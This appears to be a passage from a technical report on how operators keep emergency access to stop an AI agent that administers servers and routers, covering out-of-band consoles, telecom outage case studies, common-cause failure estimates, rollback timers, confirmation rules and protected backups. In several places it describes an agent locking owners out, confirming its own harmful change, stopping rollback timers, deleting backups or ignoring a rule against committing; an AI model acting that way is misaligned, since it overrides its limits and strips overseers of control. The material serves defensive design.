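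| Console server, cellular link | Works if the server offers a serial login | Works, and can repair the router | Works only if the startup menu appears on the serial port |
| Switched power strip, cellular link | Can stop the server but not remove the rule | Can stop the server but not repair the router | Can restart the server, which rarely helps |

The cellular link explains much of the difference in the router column. A BMC on a dedicated port would also fail there if the owner could reach it only through the office line.

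A firm of a dozen people probably wouldn't buy the whole set. A dedicated BMC port and a cellular router would let the owner stop the agent in the first two cases and repair the server in the first and third. Some cellular routers also have a serial socket, and connecting it to the office router's console with a single cable could make the remaining repair possible.

### What a cloud customer has instead

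Many firms rent virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software on a cloud provider's hardware. These customers can't plug in a cable or use the BMCs, which belong to the provider. The provider instead gives them a website for managing their machines, a serial console that imitates a cable connection, and a stop command.

Serial consoles gave operators a way to reach cloud machines when remote login failed. Petri's *Access Azure Virtual Machines Using the Serial Console Recovery Tool* describes almost exactly the firm's first failure, in which a firewall rule blocks remote login to a cloud machine that the customer can't physically reach. When AWS, Amazon's cloud service, introduced its own serial console, it said that the only remedy for an unresponsive machine on its service had been to shut it down and attach its disk to a second machine for repair.

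The serial console works even if the machine has no network connection, according to AWS's *EC2 Serial Console for instances*. It also bypasses the firewall rules that customers set in AWS's own network, because the connection runs outside that network, according to AWS's *Configure access to the EC2 Serial Console*. So a bad firewall rule or a wrong route on the rented machine does not block the console. Microsoft's Azure cloud has a similar console that can also force a machine to restart.

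Operators must set up serial console access beforehand. AWS customers must enable the console for their account in each region, give individual users permission and, to repair a Linux machine, set a password on it. AWS's standard images come without a password login. Google Cloud also turns interactive access off by default, and its standard Linux images do not let local users log in with a password, according to *Troubleshooting using the serial console*.

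Administrators normally log in to these machines with keys, so they may never have needed a password before the emergency. Microsoft and Google Cloud both let them set one from outside the machine, though Google's method involves a restart.

A machine that will not start needs more preparation. AWS's *Prerequisites for the EC2 Serial Console* requires the virtual machine to be in the "running" state, and on most versions of Linux the customer must have configured the startup menu to appear on the serial port. The customer's browser must also be able to reach AWS. An agent that administers the office firewall could therefore block access to the console from the office, even though it can't block the console at the machine. If nobody has made these preparations, operators can still use the older method, described in AWS's *How do I access the EC2 Serial Console*, of correcting the startup settings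 from a rescue machine and then restarting the original.

Like the BMC's power control, the stop command comes in orderly and forced versions. The default version in AWS's *Methods for stopping an instance* asks the operating system to shut down. A "force" option tries the default stop first and forces the machine off only if that fails. Another option skips the operating system's shutdown. AWS recommends combining these two options for customers who want to be sure that the machine will stop without waiting for an orderly shutdown.

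AWS has let customers skip the operating system shutdown only since July 2025. *Amazon EC2 now supports skipping the operating system shutdown* (2025) presents the option as a way to recover faster when copies of the data exist elsewhere. It is also useful for stopping an agent because it does not rely on an operating system that the agent administers. The machine may lose or corrupt data that it has not yet written to disk, and it may skip its shutdown scripts. AWS adds that, in rare cases, writes to disks or other shared resources can occur after a forced stop, so a "stopped" status does not guarantee that all writes have ended.

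All these channels depend on the provider's login system. On AWS this is Identity and Access Management (IAM), which AWS says must authenticate and authorize every operation. The serial console and the stop command do not depend on the machine's network, and a forced stop does not depend on its operating system either, but the same set of accounts and permissions controls the customer's access to them. Azure also requires a suitable role, and Google Cloud checks keys stored in the customer's project or machine settings.

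If the agent administers only the rented machine and has no rights in the cloud account, it can't change who is allowed to stop the machine, so this arrangement favors the owner. But if the agent administers the whole account, it can remove the owner's permission, and AWS would then reject the owner's order to stop the machine.

IAM can also become partly unavailable without any action by the agent. Customers change accounts and permissions through a central system in Northern Virginia, which serves all of AWS's commercial regions. Each region checks requests against its own copy of the settings, so it can keep checking them if it loses contact with Virginia. An owner who already has permission to stop a machine can usually still stop it, but the agent also keeps its existing permissions.

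Changing those permissions is harder. AWS's *Appendix A* lists creating roles, attaching permissions and changing passwords among the actions that need the central system. If that system fails, the owner might be unable to create an emergency account or remove the agent's access, and some security keys used for signing in might not work. AWS advises customers to prepare a fallback that uses accounts and permissions they already have.

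## Why have emergency channels failed when they were needed?

Between 2019 and 2023, Google, Facebook, the Canadian carrier Rogers and the Australian carrier Optus each brought down a large part of their own network during routine work. Engineers then struggled to get in and repair the networks because their access depended on something the initial failure had disabled, even though all four companies employ specialists in this kind of problem. No AI agent was involved, although the program behind Google's outage had the kind of broad access an agent might have.

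### Repair tools that needed the broken network

Google's outage began at 11:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 2, 2019, when a maintenance program shut down the software that directs traffic across Google's network. Google Cloud (2019) traced the shutdown to two wrong settings and a bug. One setting told the traffic software to stop during maintenance, and the other made it eligible for a rare type of maintenance. The bug let the program shut down machines in several locations at once, although the maintenance was in only one. Google ran several copies of the traffic software in each location so that losing one would not matter, but the program stopped every copy in several locations.

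The network kept running on its last instructions for a few minutes, as designed. Then routes between the affected sites dropped out, and traffic crowded onto the remaining links. Virtual machines in four of Google's cloud regions became unreachable. Engineers received an alert within two minutes, but their diagnostic tools shared the same congested links, and some failed. The backup plans included traveling to high-security sites and lowering the priority of less important traffic, and both took time.

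By 13:01 the engineers had found the cause and halted the maintenance program, which prevented further damage but did not restore lost capacity. The traffic software had lost its configuration in the shutdown, so they had to rebuild the configuration and send it out again. Capacity began to return at 15:19, and full service resumed at 16:10. Stopping the program took 76 minutes, and undoing what it had done took another three hours. Someone who stops an agent may well find a similar ratio between the time needed to stop it and the time needed to repair the damage.

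The hidden dependency was link capacity. The links to the equipment still carried data, but too little. Management traffic that shares links with customer traffic has this weakness unless someone has reserved capacity for it, even if software keeps the two separate.

Facebook's outage on October 4, 2021 lasted almost six hours. A private network, called the backbone, connects the company's data centers. According to the account Facebook published the day after the outage, a maintenance command meant to assess the backbone's capacity instead disconnected all the data centers. Facebook had an audit tool to block such mistakes, but a bug in the tool let the command through.

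A safety feature then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites run the DNS servers that translate its web names into numerical addresses. If one of these servers can't reach the data centers, it stops advertising its address to the internet, because its site probably has a bad connection and another site can do the job. This time every site lost contact at once, so all the servers stopped advertising their addresses and nobody could reach them, even though they were still running.

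Facebook's engineers couldn't reach the data centers over the ordinary network, and the loss of DNS disabled many of their internal repair tools. The out-of-band network was down as well, and Facebook has not explained why. That network may have crossed the backbone somewhere, or it may have needed DNS or a login service to let anyone in. The only hidden dependency Facebook has confirmed is the repair tools' reliance on DNS. ThousandEyes, which sells routing monitoring, guessed in *4 Reasons Facebook Went Down So Badly Last Week* (2021) that Facebook had no out-of-band access at all, but Facebook's account lists out-of-band access among the things that failed.

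So Facebook sent engineers to its data centers, which are hard to enter and contain equipment that is hard to modify even with physical access. Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* repeats news reports that engineers could not get into the buildings, while Facebook says only that the access procedures took extra time. Facebook argued that better day-to-day security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That is reasonable if the event is rare, but an operator whose agent edits the network every day should expect to need the emergency route more often than Facebook did.

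### A management network that ran on the core

Rogers' management network ran over the core network that it was supposed to help repair. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a report for the Canadian telecommunications regulator, the CRTC, reconstructs the outage of July 8, 2022. At 4:43 a.m. Eastern time, staff cleaning up router settings deleted a filter that limited which routes certain routers passed on to the core. The core routers received more routes than they could process and had no overload limit. They crashed within fifteen minutes, and more than 12 million customers lost service.

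The deletion was part of the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade that Rogers had initially rated as high risk. The company's risk algorithm counted earlier successes in favor of later changes, though those successes were little evidence of how dangerous the deletion was. By the sixth phase the rating had dropped to low, so the change went ahead without laboratory testing or senior approval. An operator who relaxes the approval requirements for an agent's work after a run of good results is applying much the same rule.

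When the core failed, engineers working remotely also lost access to the management network. The network operations center had no backup line from another carrier. Staff could hardly discuss the problem because most of their phones and home connections were also on Rogers. People reached the operations center about two hours after the deletion, and the company sent other carriers' SIM cards to its remote sites nearly five hours after it. Technicians had to travel to routers they normally managed remotely.

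Losing access harmed the diagnosis most. The engineers had no error logs from the failed routers, and several changes had been made that night, so they first undid the wrong one. They took about 14 hours to identify the cause. Service then returned gradually until 7:00 the next morning, 26 hours after the outage began. Google's engineers, who had poor access to their equipment rather than none, had found their fault in 76 minutes. The faults were different, so the comparison is only suggestive. But an emergency channel that could switch machines off and on without showing their logs would not have shortened those 14 hours by much.

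Optus failed in a similar way sixteen months later, at 4:05 a.m. on November 8, 2023. The outage affected 10.2 million subscribers, according to the Australian Senate inquiry's *The Optus network outage*. Optus received a burst of changed routing information during a routine software upgrade at an internet exchange run by its parent company, Singtel. The changes spread through the network until about 90 routers each reached a preset safety limit and disconnected themselves from the core. Singtel denied that its upgrade was the root cause, and Optus accepted that its own routers had been wrongly configured.

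Optus had duplicated its equipment in several layers and places, but the duplicates had the same safety limit and received the same routes, so the limit triggered on every router and took Optus's national network offline. Kelly Bayer Rosmarin, then the chief executive, told senators that her team had not known about the limit. Rogers's routers, by contrast, crashed because they lacked overload protection.

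Optus engineers could not restart the routers remotely while the network was down, according to iTnews' *Optus had not contemplated an outage as big as November 8*. Optus's remote access depended on the routers it was supposed to restart. Parliament of Australia's *Optus' response to the network outage* says staff instead rebooted about 100 devices at 14 sites by hand. They began around 10:30 a.m., more than six hours into the outage, and Optus declared the outage over at 4 p.m.

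The emergency fallback between mobile networks also failed in both countries. A phone that loses its own carrier can usually make an emergency call over a rival's network. At Rogers, the radio masts stayed on after the core had failed, so many phones remained attached to them and never tried another network. At Optus, the newer masts shut themselves off, but some older 3G masts stayed on without being able to carry calls, and phones near them also failed to switch. At least 2,697 callers could not reach Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number, though Optus had at first reported 229. Rival networks could have carried the calls in both outages, but phones did not switch to them because the failed network still appeared to be working.

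### Did anyone learn from this?

Rogers rebuilt its emergency access. Xona reports that the company now has a management network physically and logically separate from customer traffic, lines from other carriers at its operations center and other critical sites, and SIM cards from rival carriers for its whole incident team. The CRTC's *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024), sent to a Rogers vice president, records that the company confirmed it had carried out all the measures. Xona judged them satisfactory, relying mainly on documents, meetings and written answers from Rogers.

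Australia made emergency access a rule. A government review recommended that carriers be able to reach and use their management tools remotely when the core network fails, with enough network redundancy to do it. The Australian Government (2024) agreed, noting that Optus had already said it was doing so. Guidance from the industry body Communications Alliance, *G675:2025 Network Management for Emergency Calls* (2025), followed. In October 2025, nearly two years after the outage, the communications regulator, ACMA (2025), announced that an enforceable industry code now contained the requirement. A separate rule took effect on November 1, 2025. It requires a mast that loses its connection to the core network and can't carry emergency calls to stop offering phones any connection, which ACMA's *Stronger consumer protections during telco outages* (2025) calls "wilting".

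Optus had a deadlier failure in September 2025, when a firewall upgrade blocked emergency calls across several states for almost 14 hours. ChannelNews' *Optus Outsourcing Blamed For Loss of Control In Deadly Triple Zero Outage* reports that 605 people tried to call and 150 got through. Manekar and Lahiri (2025) link the outage to two deaths and report that an inquiry found at least ten mistakes in the upgrade.

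This is weak evidence on whether Optus had fixed its remote access, because the engineers were not locked out of the firewall. They did not realize what it was blocking, and Kerry Schott, who led the inquiry, singled out the long failure to recognize and respond to warning signs. Of the four things a stop or a repair needs (path, authority, effect and confirmation), confirmation was missing, and a better emergency line would not have supplied it.

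A closer repeat was the November 2025 outage at the internet company Cloudflare. It also kept many customers from logging in to the control panel they would have used to route their traffic around the outage. Companies that have lost their own emergency access, and the regulators who dealt with them, seem to have learned the lesson, but few others have.

### Why two channels fail together

A common-cause failure is one event that disables both a system and its backup. Engineers who assess power stations and chemical plants estimate the risk of such failures with a short calculation, usually called the beta-factor model. The same calculation also works for control channels.

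Suppose an operator has an ordinary channel and an emergency one, and that at any given moment each is out of action with probability p. A share b of each channel's failures comes from events that disable both channels, and the rest affect only one. The operator loses both channels if a shared event has happened, which has probability bp, or if each channel has failed separately, which has probability (1 − b)p multiplied by itself. Adding the two gives a close approximation:

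P(both fail) ≈ bp + ((1 − b)p)²

Suppose each channel is down 1% of the time (p = 0.01) and one failure in ten is shared (b = 0.1). The probability of losing both channels is 0.001 from shared failures plus 0.000081 from separate failures that coincide, for a total of about 0.0011. If the two channels were independent, it would be 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The shared failures therefore make losing both channels about eleven times as likely.

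| Share of failures that hit both channels (b) | Chance that both are down, with p = 0.01 | Roughly one moment in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 900 |
| 0.5 | 0.0050 | 200 |
| 1 | 0.0100 | 100 |

People usually turn to the emergency channel because the ordinary one has already failed. If each channel has a 1% chance of being down, and 10% of failures come from a cause that disables both (b = 0.1), then the emergency channel has about an 11% chance of being down when the ordinary one is. If the channels failed independently, that chance would be 1%.

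Buying a third channel hardly helps if the same events can disable it, since the chance of losing all three is still about 0.0010. Nearly all of the remaining risk is in the shared term, so the money is better spent on reducing b. Rogers is the extreme case because its management network depended on the core. Every complete failure of the core disabled both, and better equipment in the management network would have made no difference.

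Safety engineers often assume a b between 1% and 10% for duplicated hardware. Those figures suit pumps and sensors that wear out or that technicians occasionally set up wrongly, but they are far too low for two channels that one AI agent administers.

An agent with access to both the normal and emergency channels can disable both through the same mistake. If it wrongly concludes that a port or an account is unnecessary, it will probably apply that conclusion everywhere it has rights, because operators want administrators to keep settings consistent. Emergency channels are especially vulnerable because an account that nobody has used for a year or a cellular line that carries no traffic looks unnecessary. Humans make similar mistakes: Rogers's staff deleted a crucial filter during a cleanup.

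Google had placed copies of its traffic software in different locations so that they would fail separately, but a single maintenance program had rights over all of them, which removed the separation. Shared software can also make separate computers fail together without any administrator making a local change, as when CrowdStrike's faulty security update crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024.

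Past breakdowns are a poor guide to b when the threat is an intruder or a hostile agent. Someone who wants to keep the operator out will deliberately disable the second channel as well as the first. If the agent knows that both channels exist and has the rights to disable them, b is close to 1, and the bottom row of the table applies: two channels protect the operator about as well as one. Even that row may understate the risk, because p was an estimate of accidental failures and a deliberate attack adds to it.

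Removing the agent's rights over one of the channels lowers b again, to the level set by whatever else the two channels share, such as a power supply, a cable duct or a login directory. Those are ordinary engineering problems, and the 1% to 10% range becomes plausible again. But the rights are easy to give back by accident. In the small firm whose agent runs one server and one router, the owner might give the agent the password to the server's baseboard management controller (BMC) so that it can install the BMC's security updates. The updates are useful, but the agent can then lock the owner out of both the server and the BMC, which the owner would need to recover the server.

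### What drills miss

All four companies tested their defenses against disaster before the outages. Facebook ran "storm" drills, in which it took a service, a data center or a whole region offline and checked how the remaining systems performed. The drills helped in October 2021, when data centers were drawing tens of megawatts less power than usual and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Engineers who had practiced restarts brought the load back gradually and without another large failure. But Facebook had never simulated the loss of its backbone, so the drills had prepared staff to restore services once they had access, but not to regain access in the first place.

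Parliament of Australia's *Risk and resiliency* records 42 regular tests of Optus's backup arrangements, a simulated outage of an entire state, and a major review of the network's architecture that finished in October 2023, a month before the outage. Lambo Kanagaratnam, who ran the company's networks, told the inquiry that losing 90 routers in one outage was "not something that we contemplated". At Rogers, drills had not revealed that the operations center had no backup line and that the staff had no independent way to talk. Xona took the missing backup line as a sign that Rogers had not thoroughly practiced its recovery plan.

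These drills tested failures that the planners already had in mind. They always left part of the network running, because a carrier can't switch off its core for a test. If the emergency channel depended on the part still running, the drill couldn't reveal that dependence. A Rogers engineer could have logged in to the management network on any normal day and confirmed that it worked, but that wouldn't have shown whether it would work without the core.

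Since the outage, Rogers has held tabletop drills, in which people talk through an imagined failure. Xona recommends going further and rehearsing broad failures of routing and DNS. Tabletop drills help settle who calls whom, but they are poor at finding hidden dependencies, because a participant can say they would log in over the management network without anyone testing whether that would work.

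Operators can get much of the benefit of a full rehearsal by disconnecting their own staff instead of their customers. Rogers could have cut its operations center off from its own network for an hour, taken away the staff's Rogers phones and asked them to read the log of one distant router. It would have found the missing line and the missing SIM cards without customers noticing. The test can miss some dependencies, though. If Facebook's out-of-band network crossed the backbone at some point far from the engineers, it would have passed while the backbone was up. Finding that kind of dependency takes a laboratory copy of the network, or someone to trace every cable, name server and login server that the emergency route uses.

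The small firm can test its emergency channels easily. A colleague unplugs the office internet line, and the owner, at home, tries to log in to the BMC over the cellular link and to the router over its console cable. Leaving the office router switched off for a weekend would also show whether the BMC still relies on it for a network address. Any drill would have revealed the console's keyboard problem within a minute to the writer who was locked out of a rented server.

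Some regulators now require tests. Australia's review called for carriers to test the emergency-call system from end to end every six months, including how it behaves during different types of outage. ACMA's *Access to the emergency call service during network outages* describes rules that require carriers to check that emergency calls get through, including when a phone has to use another carrier's network. That would have been the right test for the Rogers and Optus outages, in which phones stayed connected to masts that could not carry their calls instead of switching to another network.

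### How often to test

An emergency channel can stop working without anyone noticing, because nobody uses it between emergencies. A SIM card expires, someone changes a password, or a technician borrows a cable. Safety engineers call a scheduled check for such faults a proof test, and a simple rule shows how much a given schedule achieves.

Suppose hidden faults arise on average r times a year, and the operator tests the channel every T years and immediately repairs any faults they find. The expected number of faults between two tests is rT. A fault is as likely to appear early in the interval as late, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The channel is therefore out of service for about rT/2 of the time.

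At r = 0.2, or one hidden fault every five years, yearly tests leave the channel dead for 10% of the time. Six-monthly tests, the interval that Australia chose for emergency calls, would leave it dead for 5%, and monthly tests for 0.8%. (The rule slightly overstates the answer when rT is large. The exact figure for yearly tests is 9.4%.)

The calculation for two channels used a downtime of 1% for each. At this fault rate, the emergency channel stays at 1% only if someone tests it about every five weeks. If the operator tests it once a year, it is down about 10% of the time, not counting failures that take down both channels at once.

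The rule also assumes that the test can detect every fault, which the four outages give good reason to doubt. Suppose the monthly test misses a fifth of the faults, perhaps because people always run it with the main network up. Those faults arise at a rate of 0.04 a year and stay. After five years there is an 18% chance that at least one is present, compared with 0.8% for the faults the test can detect. Testing weekly instead of monthly would barely reduce the total risk, but one test a year with the main network disconnected would reduce it a great deal. A dependency in the original design, like Rogers's, is present from the first day, so no fault rate describes it.

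Agents also change the fault rate, r. One fault every five years might be a reasonable rate for equipment that people alter a few times a month. An agent may alter settings many times a day, and some of those changes will affect what the emergency channel relies on. If the rate rises tenfold, to two faults a year, a channel tested monthly will be dead about 8% of the time, and getting back to 0.8% requires testing every three days.

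Nobody wants to run these tests by hand, but a small scheduled program can do so from a machine that the agent does not administer. The program should alert the owner if a result fails to arrive, because otherwise a checker that has stopped running produces no alerts, just like one that finds the channel healthy. The agent could also run the tests on time and write up the results, but it would need a login to the emergency channel, which pushes b back towards 1. The operator would also be relying on the agent's own report that the means of stopping it still works.

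## How can a bad network or firewall change be undone?

If a bad setting locks an operator out, many routers can restore their old settings automatically. The ordinary route then works again within minutes, so the operator doesn't always need an emergency channel.

### Settings that expire unless someone confirms them

On a Juniper router, an administrator edits a draft of the settings, which takes effect only when they commit it. Juniper's *Commit the Configuration* explains that the router then checks the draft for syntax errors, saves a numbered copy of the current settings, and activates the new ones. The check catches a misspelled command but not a correctly written firewall rule that locks the administrator out.

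Juniper routers can undo a bad change automatically if the administrator applies it with the "commit confirmed" command. The new settings take effect at once and the router starts a timer, ten minutes by default. If the administrator enters another commit before the time is up, the settings stay. Otherwise the router reloads the previous ones. The default is also ten minutes for programs that configure the router, according to Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF*.

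Suppose the small firm has a Juniper router, and the owner, who is at home, has told the agent to use "commit confirmed" for every change and leave the confirming to the owner. At 14:00 the agent adds a firewall rule that mistakenly blocks all logins from outside the office.

| Time | Router | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Saves the old settings, activates the new rule, starts the timer | Remote login freezes |
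| 14:02 | Keeps the new rule | Tries to log in to check the change and gets no answer |
| 14:10 | Has received no confirmation, so reloads the old settings | Still waiting |
| 14:11 | Accepts remote logins again | Logs in and finds the rule gone |

Nobody had to drive to the office, and the owner didn't need to know which setting was wrong. Accounts on a Juniper router are part of the same settings, so the timer would also have restored a login that the agent had deleted. But the timer didn't stop the agent, though a timer on the agent itself might have. Unless someone explains the mistake, the agent may add the same rule again at 14:15. The timer also undoes good changes that nobody confirms, such as one the agent makes while the owner is asleep.

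Cisco routers can restore their saved settings if an administrator doesn't confirm a change in time, but there is no default time limit. According to Cisco's *Configuration Replace and Configuration Rollback*, the administrator must set a limit in minutes, then enter "configure confirm" before it runs out. The router can also revert when a command fails or after a set period without activity. It compares the saved settings with the current ones and applies only the differences, so the parts that still work aren't interrupted. In very rare cases, it can't remove a setting without a restart.

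Ubuntu Linux has a similar command for a server's network settings, "netplan try", which applies the new settings and restores the old ones after 120 seconds unless the user accepts them at a prompt. Some networks take more than a minute to settle after a change, so this leaves little time. The original proposal, Launchpad's *[FFE] 'netplan try' feature in netplan 0.35*, describes the prompt as a way to make sure the user still has access. Netplan manages addresses and routes, so it could restore access to the firm's server after a wrong address was set, but not after a firewall port was closed or an account was deleted.

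Automatic reversal can fail. One user removed an address from a server, ran "netplan try" and lost remote login, and the connection did not return after two minutes. Hershberger (2025), in *[Bug 2083029] Re*, found that Netplan had restored the old files but the program that runs the network never picked them up. A fix and new automated tests reached Ubuntu 24.04 in July 2025, as Rosbrook (2025) announced in *[ubuntu/noble-updates] netplan.io 1.1.2-2~ubuntu24.04.2 (Accepted)*. Netplan's manual advises users to verify that the old settings have returned, which is hard to do when locked out. An operator should test the reversal once, with a working console available, before relying on it.

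### Who gets to confirm?

When a person working from home confirms a change, the confirmation proves that remote login still works, because it arrived that way. The firm's agent runs on the server in the office and connects to the router from inside the building, so its confirmation doesn't prove that remote login works. If the agent added the bad rule, checked that the router still answered, as a careful engineer would, and then confirmed, the owner would be locked out with no timer running to undo the change.

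NETCONF, a standard protocol that lets programs configure network equipment, also allows ten minutes by default to confirm a change before the device reverts it. Under the rules reproduced in RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2013), only the session that made the change can confirm it, unless that session attached a token, which lets any session that presents it confirm the change. If there is no token and the session ends before the deadline, the device reverts immediately. These rules protect the connection between the device and whoever made the change. That suits a remote engineer, but an agent in the same office as the router could keep its own connection and confirm a change that had cut off its operators. A token wouldn't prevent this, because the agent would have set it and would know it.

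An agent can also confirm a change by accident. On a Juniper router, an ordinary commit counts as confirmation, so an unrelated edit at 14:04 would make the 14:00 rule permanent. The router would still have the old settings saved, but somebody would need access to the router to load them.

Some developers have a tool server confirm changes instead of the model. The server is a program that sits between the model and the router, holds the router's login, and offers the model a limited set of actions. The one described in Glama's *juniper-junos-mcp* first gets a preview of the proposed change from the router, so whoever approves the change sees the router's output instead of the model's description. The model can then apply only what the server has previewed. The server commits the change with a five-minute timer, opens a new session to the router, and confirms only if the router responds.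 PyPI's *MCP server for junos-ops* describes another tool server with a similar health check, which lets the timer run out if the check fails. That server also runs every risky action as a dry run by default, though the AI assistant can turn this off.

Both servers test the connection from wherever they run. In the firm, that would probably be the office, so the test would pass even while the owner was locked out. The test has to come from outside, for example from a small program on a rented machine that logs in over the internet as the owner does. Only that program or the owner should be able to confirm the change.

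The agent must also have no other login to the router. An account that can make a change with a timer can generally make one without it, and that change would not need to be confirmed. Glama's copy of the documentation similarly describes the permissions on the router's own account as the limit that holds whatever the model does.

On the server, the firm can't separate the roles so easily. Netplan's timer is a process on the machine that the agent administers, and Netplan accepts a signal from another process as confirmation. An agent with full administrator rights could send that signal or stop the timer. "netplan try" can still undo many honest mistakes, but it doesn't protect against an agent that acts to keep the change.

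### Keeping a bad change from going live

Ten minutes without remote login is a serious outage for a hospital, so operators also try to stop bad changes before they take effect.

Some firewalls have a protected rule that keeps administrator access open regardless of the other rules. pfSense, a firewall program common in small offices, has one by default. According to Netgate's *Rule Methodology*, the rule lets any machine on the office network reach the firewall's management ports. The owner at home would still be shut out, but could phone a colleague at the office and talk them through removing the bad rule. Netgate's *Troubleshooting Access when Locked Out of the Firewall* recommends this over travelling to the site.

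Calico, which applies firewall rules across many servers, has a list of ports that stay open on all of them, including the one for remote login. Tigera's *Protect hosts and VMs* shows that the list allows remote login from any address by default, so intruders can also attempt it. Operators can restrict remote login to the address from which they administer the servers. That address should be fixed, because a home connection's address can change, and the list would then no longer admit them.

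Administrators can switch off protected rules. Netgate recommends that security-conscious sites do so and replace the rule with a list of trusted machines or, preferably, an isolated management network. Tigera warns that programs on a server often have enough privileges to override Calico's rules there. A protected firewall rule also doesn't help if the agent deletes the route to the owner's home. These rules guard against a common mistake, but they constrain an agent only if they are on a device it does not administer.

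Another approach is to let the agent propose changes but not apply them. The operator keeps the router's settings as text files in a repository, which records every version. The agent submits an edit, a person or a checking program accepts or rejects it, and a separate program with the router's login applies the accepted edits. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) also separates drafting a change from executing it. This review of 185 sources on agents in network and computer operations found fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that change settings. *NetConfArena* (2026), which introduces a test of agents on network configuration, reports that few operators would let an agent configure a live network directly.

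The separation has to hold even if the model ignores its instructions. Juniper's *network automation with ai and junos mcp server* (2025) describes a tool server that lets the model load and commit settings. Juniper's *managing junos devices with context file* (2026) suggests giving the model a written rule never to commit without the operator's approval. If the model ignores or loses that rule, as happened with Summer Yue's inbox, it can still use the tool to commit changes.

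Juniper's tool server also enforces a check before it loads any settings. It compares each line with a list of forbidden patterns and rejects the whole change if one matches. The example list blocks changes to the main administrator's password and to other users' login credentials. The check works even if the model no longer has its instructions in context, provided the agent can't edit the list. But it examines only the wording of each line, so a new firewall rule or a deleted route would pass unless someone had added a pattern to forbid it.

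A better check calculates what the change would do. Bilal and colleagues point out that network engineers already have well-developed tools that calculate whether a change would cut off part of a network. For the firm, the check would test whether a login from the owner's home could still reach the router and the server under the new settings. The owner could understand the answer without being able to judge a page of router commands.

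Such checks can fail because of a bug, as when Facebook's audit tool let through the command that caused its 2021 outage, or because their model of the network is out of date. A confirmation from outside tests the owner's actual access instead of predicting it. The two methods will often fail for different reasons, so an operator should use both if possible.

Larger operators also apply a change to a small part of their equipment first and wait before continuing. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes how this staged rollout saved Meta, Facebook's parent company, from a much larger outage. A faulty update to the program that starts and stops Meta's software caused the program to stop jobs that should have kept running. One of those jobs stored data that the program itself needed, so the program went down too, and engineers could not use it to reverse the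 update. Because the update had reached only one data center, they could send users' traffic elsewhere. They then used a separate recovery tool to start a copy of the program with the faulty part switched off, and reversed the update in the normal way.

Meta had software to detect this kind of circular dependency, but one occurred anyway. The recovery tool worked because it did not need the broken program and the team had practiced with it. The firm has only one router, so it can't stage changes and depends more heavily on the check and the timer.

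### What a timer can't bring back

A router's settings are easy to restore because they are a short text and the router keeps the old version. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring anything exactly: someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever restores it must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen the changed state or acted on it.

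Even a firewall rule can fail the last condition. If the agent had opened a port at 14:00 instead of closing one, an intruder could have entered before 14:10, and restoring the old settings would only have closed the port after the intruder was inside. An email to a customer fails the condition as soon as the customer reads it. Other actions are partly reversible. *NaSh* (2025), a design for controlling computers in ordinary language, notes that some services allow an undo only within a time limit, and others undo the action but not the payment. It proposes that services publish such limits.

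Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes by how far their effects can be undone. Their draft put 31 tools in the class for exact restoration, but when Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 that included all 31, only two tools ended up in that class. Sufi mostly approved ratings that an AI had suggested, so the review does not settle which version is right. Even so, an operator shouldn't rely on the label "reversible" without checking it.

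Deleted data meets the first condition only if a copy exists. *Parallax* (2026), a design for controlling agents, would save the earlier state before every destructive action and require a person's approval for irreversible actions that affect outside systems. STRATUS, a cloud-repair system summarized in *POLAR* (2026), saves a checkpoint before each set of repairs, and a dedicated undo agent reverses the repairs if they make matters worse. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, found a way to roll back in only 27 of 435 works, and rollback was rarest for outside effects such as payments and deletions.

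*Parallax*'s claim that nothing within the system's own domain is truly irreversible holds only as long as the saved copy survives. A snapshot, a saved image of a disk at one moment, is quick to make and restore, but an agent with administrator rights can delete it along with the data if the snapshot is on the firm's server. At PocketOS, the command that deleted the live database also deleted its backups.

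At least one backup copy has to be kept where none of the agent's logins work. The simplest arrangement is a separate machine or storage account that logs in to the server and fetches the data. The server has no login to the backup, so the agent can't find one there. Many storage services can also lock a copy and refuse every request to delete it until a set date. If the agent administers the firm's cloud account, the copy should be in a different account that uses a different owner's login.

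How much a firm loses in a deletion depends on how often it makes backups. With nightly backups, it loses up to a day's records, or half a day's on average. The firm also has to keep copies for longer than it might take to notice the damage. If an agent has been corrupting invoices for three weeks and the oldest copy is two weeks old, every copy contains bad invoices. Router settings have the same problem. A Juniper router keeps at most 49 old versions, so if an agent commits twenty changes a day, the last version a person approved is gone in about two and a half days. Cisco's archive holds at most 14, although it can be on another machine. A firm using either router could copy a known good version somewhere safe.

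Restoring a copy can itself cause damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, an agent edited a file, someone else added legitimate work, and restoring the whole earlier file erased that work. Merging the versions kept both sets of changes when they were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve. In a database, undoing the agent's change could remove a new record and leave everything looking exactly as it had before the agent acted, so nobody would notice the loss.

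If the firm's agent deletes some customer records at noon and the owner finds out at four, restoring last night's backup over the live system would also erase the day's orders. The owner should load the backup onto a separate machine and copy only the missing records across. This is slower, and the owner may never have done it. Meta regularly tests that it can recover its databases from their backups. A small firm can do the same by restoring a backup to a spare machine and opening a few customers' files.

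## How do operators keep their access and withdraw the agent's?

Operators can load a saved router configuration only if they can log in. After an incident, their logins must keep working and the agent's must stop, but both usually depend on the same login system. A fault in that system can lock out every operator at once. An agent can also often keep working for some time after an operator disables its account.

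### Accounts for when logins fail

Larger organizations usually run their logins through an identity provider, a central service that confirms users' identities for email, servers and cloud accounts. An emergency account, often called a break-glass account, is a login for use when that service or the normal logins fail. AWS's *Break glass access* lists occasions for using one, including an outage or security incident at the identity provider and a disaster in which an organization loses its whole cloud team.

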